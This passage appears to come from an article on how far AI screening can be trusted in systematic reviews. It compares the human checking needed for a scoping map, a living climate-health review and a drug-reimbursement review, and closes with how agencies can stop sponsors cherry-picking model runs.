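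The first two questions follow the joint position statement, in which Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to consider who will use the review and how much risk of error they can tolerate. NICE uses somewhat different criteria to choose its own AI projects, which Sonabend-Friend lists as impact, readiness, how common the task is, and risk (compliance, operational and reputational). These criteria help an organisation decide what is worth automating, but they are less useful for deciding whether to read the output, because harm to patients isn't a separate item.

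### Three reviews

**A scoping map** shows how much research exists on each part of a topic without pooling any results. Suppose a funder wants to know which treatments for back pain have been tested in which groups of patients, and the team must sort 2,000 trials into 100 cells, one for each combination of treatment and group. If the model misses 8% of the trials, spread evenly across the cells, a cell that should contain 25 will contain 23, and the funder will draw the same conclusion. The team can leave screening and sorting to the model and audit a few hundred of its decisions, which would also supply the validation that RAISE recommends.

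Empty cells need more care. A cell with a single trial has an 8% chance of appearing empty, and the funder might then pay for research that someone has already done. A person should therefore search again for trials in any apparently empty cell that the funder plans to fill. This takes little time, because only those cells need a second search.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz use a living review, which its authors keep updating as new studies appear, as their teaching example. It covers public health measures against the effects of climate change and was commissioned to inform national policy under time pressure. They would let an AI tool make the screening decisions if its performance is acceptable, it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. Otherwise, they would limit it to making suggestions.

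Whether unchecked screening is worthwhile depends largely on volume. If a monthly update brings 200 new records, one person can read the abstracts in three hours, and the team should do that while also keeping any record the model selects. If the update brings 5,000 records, reading them takes 75 hours a month, which is a strong reason to delegate. But the team would need 59 eligible studies to show 95% sensitivity, even if the model missed none. At two eligible studies a month, collecting them would take about two and a half years, and the model would probably change before then. Studies from earlier updates can fill the gap, although the model may have been trained on the published list of included studies.

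A missed study is easier to recover in a living review than in a single report, if the team keeps the rejected records and rescreens them with each new model version. A person should still check the data from newly included trials, since only a couple are added each month. If an update changes the conclusion or its certainty rating, people should check every decision behind that change before the team publishes the update.

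A review behind a drug-reimbursement decision needs much more human work. It can determine whether a country's patients get a drug, and a health service can't easily withdraw a drug that patients depend on. These reviews often have few trials, so one missing study or wrong standard deviation can change the estimated benefit. NICE and Canada's Drug Agency both require a human in the loop, so a company couldn't submit an unchecked review to either.

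Here, two people should screen the records, with the model as a third reader whose inclusions they also consider. With 4,000 records, the two would spend about 120 hours on abstracts, and paying for that time would cost little compared with funding a new drug nationally. For the main outcomes, two people should extract the numbers independently and compare them with the model's. They should also judge risk of bias and certainty themselves, and use a program to pool the results.

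The company that submits the review usually wants a particular answer. Two runs of one model can select different studies, so the company could run the model ten times and submit the list that best supports that answer. No such case appears in the agencies' documents. A company can rule this out by agreeing the prompt, the model version and the number of runs with the agency beforehand, and it could do this when discussing its AI plans early, as NICE requests. The agency can then rerun the model and check which trials are added or dropped.
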